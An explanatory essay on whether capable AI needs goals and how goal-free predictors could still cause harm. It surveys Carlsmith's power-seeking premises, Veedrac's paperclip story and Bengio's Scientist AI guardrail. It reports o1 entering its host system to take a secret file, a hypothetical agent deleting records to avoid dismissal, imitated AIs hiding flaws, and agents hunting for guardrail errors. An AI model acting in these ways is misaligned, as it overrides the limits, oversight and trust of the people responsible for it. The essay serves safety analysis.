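Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI to succeed at hard tasks produces behaviour like wanting, because tenacity helps it succeed. One of their examples is a security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to get a secret file from a server. The server was not running because of a mistake in the test's setup. The model found another way into the system hosting the test and started the server with a command that gave it the file.

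The example shows a model pursuing a goal that came from its task. The book's conclusion, that superhuman AI would kill everyone, depends on the AI having goals that persist beyond the task and concern the wider world. To explain how such goals could arise, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training selects for results but does not control which wants produce them. They compare this with natural selection, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners with almost no calories.

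This is a good reason to doubt that a trained system will want exactly what its developers intended, but a weaker reason to expect large, long-lasting goals. A model could end up with many odd, short-lived preferences, each tied to a certain kind of task. The book's argument for B therefore depends on what training produces, which people can test by studying trained models.

### Planning as a separate premise

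The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith avoids the problem of definition by naming the properties that make a system dangerous. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is about systems with three of them:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
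- Strategic awareness: those models represent reasonably accurately what they could do by gaining power over people and the world.

A system can have advanced capability without the other two properties. For example, a predictor might design better drugs than any chemist without making or carrying out plans of its own. Carlsmith's argument would not apply to such a system, even if people considered it highly intelligent.

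The argument has six premises, and Carlsmith estimated the probability of each by 2070, assuming that the ones before it are true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still seem attractive to deploy | 40% |
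| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

The first two premises cover much of what B asserts, and readers can disagree with them openly. Someone who agreed with Drexler that services would meet nearly every need might lower the second probability from 80% to 20%, which would reduce the total to about 1.3%. Carlsmith gives three reasons for a high figure: many valuable tasks seem to require planning, planning systems may be the easiest capable systems to build, and planning may appear even if nobody intends it. Agents that carry out long tasks are now commercial products, so the incentive to build them is hard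 to deny. Whether such systems will have objectives that lead them to seek power is a harder question, which Carlsmith addresses in the later premises.

Carlsmith's argument depends on agency as mechanism and on objectives that last long enough for power to be useful. It would stay the same if everyone defined intelligence as prediction. Charge 5 is therefore wrong that only a goal-based definition can lead from greater ability to the pursuit of goals.

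The charge also overstates what the definition implies. A high score on Legg and Hutter's formula establishes something like A. It establishes B only if one reads "goals" as the system's own goals, or defines intelligence as Omohundro's talk does. The charge does apply to that talk, and to anyone who applies Bostrom's theses to all intelligent systems without first arguing that those systems are agents.

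| Argument | Sense of agency needed | Assumed or argued for | Best objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro's drives | Mechanism and persistent goals | Assumed, in the definition of an intelligent system | Some intelligent systems may not be attempting anything |
| Bostrom's two theses | Mechanism and persistent goals | Assumed, by limiting the topic to agents | They do not show that capable systems will be agents, and limited goals may give no reason to seek power |
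| Coherence theorems | Interpretation, with preferences about outcomes | Argued for, but only from preferences that the agent already has | Some utility function fits any behaviour |
| Power-seeking theorems | Interpretation, as an optimal agent for some reward | Assumed | Developers do not choose rewards at random |
| Selection by training and the market | Interpretation, and probably mechanism | Argued for | It may favour taking up goals over holding them |
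| Yudkowsky and Soares on wanting | Mechanism and persistent goals | Argued for, from training for success | Tenacity within a task need not lead to lasting goals about the world |
| Carlsmith's six premises | Mechanism, and objectives that last long enough for power to help | Argued for, as separate premises | Planning systems with limited objectives may be easier to build than Carlsmith expects |

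## Risks from predictors that have no goals

If critics of goal-based definitions are right that base models are intelligent and have no goals, most of the classic risk arguments do not apply to base models. These models could still cause harm, because people and programs act on the text they produce. A predictor could produce a plan with disastrous side effects, write the actions of a malicious character, or imitate a dangerous AI that it predicts will exist one day. It could also become part of a larger system that pursues a goal.

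### Plans with side effects nobody wanted

Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) describes a fictional text predictor with no wants, no memory between runs, and only enough computation in each run for about ten seconds of human thought. Its owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model's answer is to buy them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model outputs a short program that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each one, and run all the code.

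The owner in the story doesn't run the program, but Veedrac imagines what could happen if the owner did. The code might crash or order far too many paperclips. But some copies of the model might detect that the copies were badly coordinated, and write code to share results and take over other computers. This would create an agent devoted to paperclips, although the network never had that goal. To suggest the program, the model only had to recognise that a helpful adviser would know about such a tool and that it might work.

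*Tools want to become agents* similarly argues that an AI that only gives advice may recommend that its owner use it as an agent, because a good plan uses all the available resources, including the AI itself.

Choosing plans only for their effectiveness can be enough to cause harm. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible plans would have disastrous side effects, and five of those are among the ten most effective plans. A plan picked at random would be disastrous 1% of the time, but one picked at random from the top ten would be disastrous half the time.

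For this to happen in practice, the predictor must produce plans far more effective than people usually write, the question must leave out something that matters, and someone must carry out the plan without noticing the problem. The first condition is doubtful for a base model, because log loss rewards likely text, and the likely answer to a question about paperclips is the name of a shop. Veedrac concedes that nothing had optimised the model to give answers so much better than its training text. But users can add that optimisation themselves by having a model write 1,000 plans and keeping the one another program rates most effective.

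One commenter on Veedrac's essay objects that optimisation power and agency are not independent under any reasonable definition. The objection is fair if agency means agency as mechanism. Veedrac accepts that the model in the story "conceived of what the result of the program would be", so the model may have selected its answer for a consequence it represented, although it had no goal that lasted beyond the answer.

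### Malicious characters

Suppose a company connects a base model to its email and files, and has it write as Sam, an assistant in the accounts department. Then the emails suggest that Sam is about to be unfairly dismissed. Some people in that position destroy records, in fiction and in real life, so the model might write a command to delete the accounts. If the software carries out the command, the accounts are deleted whether or not the model has goals.

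This route requires a context that makes such behaviour likely, a model that can write competent actions for the character, and a person or program that acts on the text. Even rare behaviour would matter at a large scale. If one session in 10,000 went this way, a million sessions would produce about 100 incidents. These would usually be unconnected, not steps in one plan, because each Sam's goal would end with the text.

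Separate characters could work together if they shared messages or records. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI that only imitates human goals could still surpass people, because it can run many copies that communicate very quickly. They argue that such a system could be dangerous even if its instinct for self-preservation were no stronger than an ordinary human's.

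### Imitating an AI from the future

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) describes a risk in asking a predictor for text so good that probably only an advanced AI could have written it. The model may predict what such an AI would write, and that AI might be misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what people want. This could happen even if no such AI exists yet, as long as the model predicts that one will.

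Suppose the prompt is the title page of a brilliant research paper dated 2035. Before considering the paper's quality, the predictor gives a probability of 0.1 that an AI wrote it. It expects one in ten papers by AIs to be this good, but only one in 1,000 papers by humans. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the author is an AI rises to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 0.92

If a fifth of such AIs would hide a deliberate flaw in their work, the paper the predictor writes has an 18% chance of containing one. For a paper of ordinary quality, which humans and AIs were equally likely to produce, the risk would be only 2%. The risk therefore grows with the quality the user asks for.

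Dating the paper 2015 would help. If the date lowered the initial probability of an AI author to 0.001, the risk for the brilliant paper would fall to about 1.8%. Some risk would remain, because a paper too good for 2015 is evidence that the date is false.

The predictor must also be able to write what the future AI would write. A weaker model might produce something closer to a science fiction villain, whose flaws a reader could spot. This risk therefore comes mainly from predictors much more capable than the people they learned from.

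### Building an agent around a predictor

People can also deliberately make a predictor part of an agent. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes language agents, which combine a language model with files and a program that selects the model's input. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town where researchers gave one resident the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party.

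| Part | What it does | In Smallville |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Interprets text and writes plans | GPT-3.5 Turbo does this for every resident |
| Stated goal | Tells the model what to work towards | The resident's description includes planning the party |
| Observation | Describes the surroundings in words | The resident learns which activities others would like |
| Memory | Stores observations, conclusions and plans | The program retrieves the entries that matter now |
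| Reflection | Has the model draw general conclusions from its memories | The resident forms views about values and relationships |
| Planning | Has the model write and revise a plan for the day | The resident fits the others' suggestions into the party |
| Action | Carries out what the model writes | The resident meets everyone in town and invites them |

The language model could have no goals during any call while the whole system pursued one for days, because the goal is stored in a file outside the network, as it is in a coding agent. The goal lasts as long as the file does. The system has agency as interpretation, since all those conversations are hard to explain without mentioning the party.

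Such a system is dangerous if it works reliably on long tasks, has access to things that matter, and has a goal that is harmful or badly worded. People can read and edit the stated goal, which is an advantage. But the system also stores the model's reflections in memory, so aims that no developer wrote could end up there.

GPT-3.5 Turbo had been through post-training, so Smallville does not show that a base model would work as well. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say in *The Scientist AI* that a model of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but that developers can easily make it goal-directed with scaffolding, instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

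### Whether tools remain tools

In 2011, Holden Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates the best route and shows it to the driver. An agent would calculate the best action and carry it out. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will outcompete such tools.

One risk comes from the economic incentive to remove human approval. If approval takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. Human checking can also stop helping as the AI improves. In chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, teams were increasingly winning because of mistakes by the humans on the opposing team.

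Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory knows that a material melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees and wants to find its melting point to within one degree. Each test shows only whether the material melts at a given temperature. Testing temperatures at random would take on the order of a thousand tests, while always testing the middle of the remaining range takes ten. AlphaGo reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

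In this second argument, "agency" has a very broad meaning. The melting-point procedure chooses actions, but it stops as soon as it has the answer. Gwern even counts attention, the mechanism that gives some parts of a network's input more weight than others, as agency, and base models already have that. The examples show that choosing actions can improve prediction, but not that a good predictor needs persistent goals.

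Barak accepts that people will build useful agents, but expects most of the agents' intelligence to come from predictors inside them. A model can learn much faster from fixed text than by acting and waiting for a reward each time.

So far the market has favoured agents over the narrow services that Drexler expected. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that AI companies are making their models more agentic because customers want agents. Barak's view fits this development, since a company can build an agent around a predictor. But an agent isn't safe just because it contains a predictor. Using a separate predictor to check what the agent is about to do could improve safety.

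### The Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a predictor, called "Scientist AI", in 2025. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June of that year to build it. Scientist AI would check the actions of AI agents, help human scientists, and support research on how to build more intelligent AI safely.

The 2025 proposal combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that developers might train the inference machine with GFlowNets, a method for sampling theories and giving them suitable weights.

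Keeping several theories matters for safety because the most probable one may underestimate a risk. Suppose an agent proposes a change to a power station. One theory, with a probability of 0.7, gives the change a 1% chance of causing an accident. Another, with a probability of 0.3, gives it a 20% chance. A system that used only the more probable theory would report a risk of 1%. Averaging over both gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.067, or 6.7%, so a guardrail that blocks anything above 5% would stop the change.

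Fornasiere and colleagues treat agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to a system). They want as much intelligence as possible with little of the other two. They use "intelligence" to mean learning, remembering and reasoning well, so their project relies on the distinction between intelligence and goal-directedness that critics of goal-based definitions draw.

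The design has changed since 2025, but its main protections against acquiring goals are:

- Training is consequence-invariant, so it never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers.
- The training objective has a single best solution, which is to give the probabilities that the data and the starting assumptions support. More computation should bring the predictor closer to it.
- The predictor keeps no memory between questions that it could use to carry out a long plan.
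- Developers can ask about a world in which the AI's answer has no effect, so that it gains nothing by making its own forecast come true.

An answer about a world where nobody reads the forecast may be wrong about the real one, where people do. Fornasiere and colleagues would instead ask the system what would happen if it gave each of several possible answers. They say getting accurate replies to these questions is still an open problem.

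### What LawZero has added

LawZero's later work explains how the Scientist AI could learn from human text without imitating the people who wrote it. Developers would first convert most of the text into records of who said what, which LawZero calls contextualisation. For example, "The Earth is flat" would become a statement that a certain person wrote those words on a certain date. If such claims became much more common on the web, a base model would become more likely to repeat them, while the Scientist AI would mainly learn more about the people who make them.

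Scientist AI would estimate the probability that each claim is true from all the evidence. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of asking whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and getting the answer 0.05. This number is the probability of rain, whereas a language model's probabilities are for which words come next.

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 safety paper adds an Explainer, which generates intermediate statements that might help answer a question, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates the probability of each statement, so the Explainer can generate creative statements without anyone having to trust it.

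A guardrail then uses the Predictor to judge whether to release an answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. The system compares that risk with the risk of harm if it gives no answer, using log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the prediction. If the risk without an answer were 1%, releasing the figure would raise the log-odds of harm by 3.75. The developers decide in advance how large an increase to allow.

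If these parts work, they address three of the routes to harm. A user can ask whether a plan would succeed instead of asking for the text that some author would write, so the system doesn't have to imitate Sam or a misaligned AI. The guardrail is meant to catch effective plans with terrible side effects.

LawZero has not yet demonstrated a complete system. The 2026 safety paper lists requirements for contextualisation but does not give a finished algorithm. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the components at scale. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes the immediate aim as building a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models.

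### Objections to the proposal

The remaining route, building an agent around the predictor, is the hardest to block. Someone could ask the predictor how likely each of three emails is to persuade a manager to transfer money, then send the one most likely to work. A few lines of code could repeat this all day. The whole system would then have the goal of getting money transferred, even though the predictor itself had no goal.

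Bengio and colleagues accept this. Their safety argument covers goals that arise inside the predictor, and they explicitly exclude deliberate misuse and agents built on top of it. They want any agency to be in separate code that people can inspect, with the guardrail checking its actions. For public use, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest allowing only factual questions, and none about how agents would behave. These measures could work well while a careful organisation controls the system, but anyone who obtained the weights could write the email loop and leave out the guardrail.

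A comment titled *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* answers that this danger is not unique to predictors, because if developers knew how to build a safe agent, it would probably be trivial for others to build an unsafe one with the same methods. That is a good reason not to reject the Scientist AI on this ground alone, but it also means the proposal cannot replace control over who has access to powerful models.

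An agent might search for the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent. An agent that submitted 1,000 harmful plans would have a 63% chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.999^1000). Bengio and colleagues' safety argument does not cover adversarial questions. Operators could limit attempts and investigate repeated refusals. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the Scientist AI with independent verification and, for some actions, human approval.

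The predictor might also contain information about a danger that its answers leave out. Researchers call the problem of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge". Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to put its reasoning into words, and that training penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent. They acknowledge that information the network cannot put into words could remain hidden. LawZero has published experiments in which models with 8 to 32 billion weights could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, and could often identify the affected sentence. Some training methods cause such disturbances, so a model might be able to distinguish training from use. If the Predictor could do this, honest answers in training would be weaker evidence of honest answers afterwards.

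Gwern's argument suggests that a system without the goal of finding things out would do science slowly. When two theories fit the data equally well, the Scientist AI averages over them and does not look for an experiment to decide between them. Bengio and colleagues reply that people can turn its predictions into experimental designs. In the melting-point example, separate code could use those predictions to estimate how much each possible test would narrow the range, then choose the best one. It would find the melting point in ten tests, as an agent would. The code would be choosing actions to reach a goal, but that goal would be limited to one measurement, and anyone could read it in the code.
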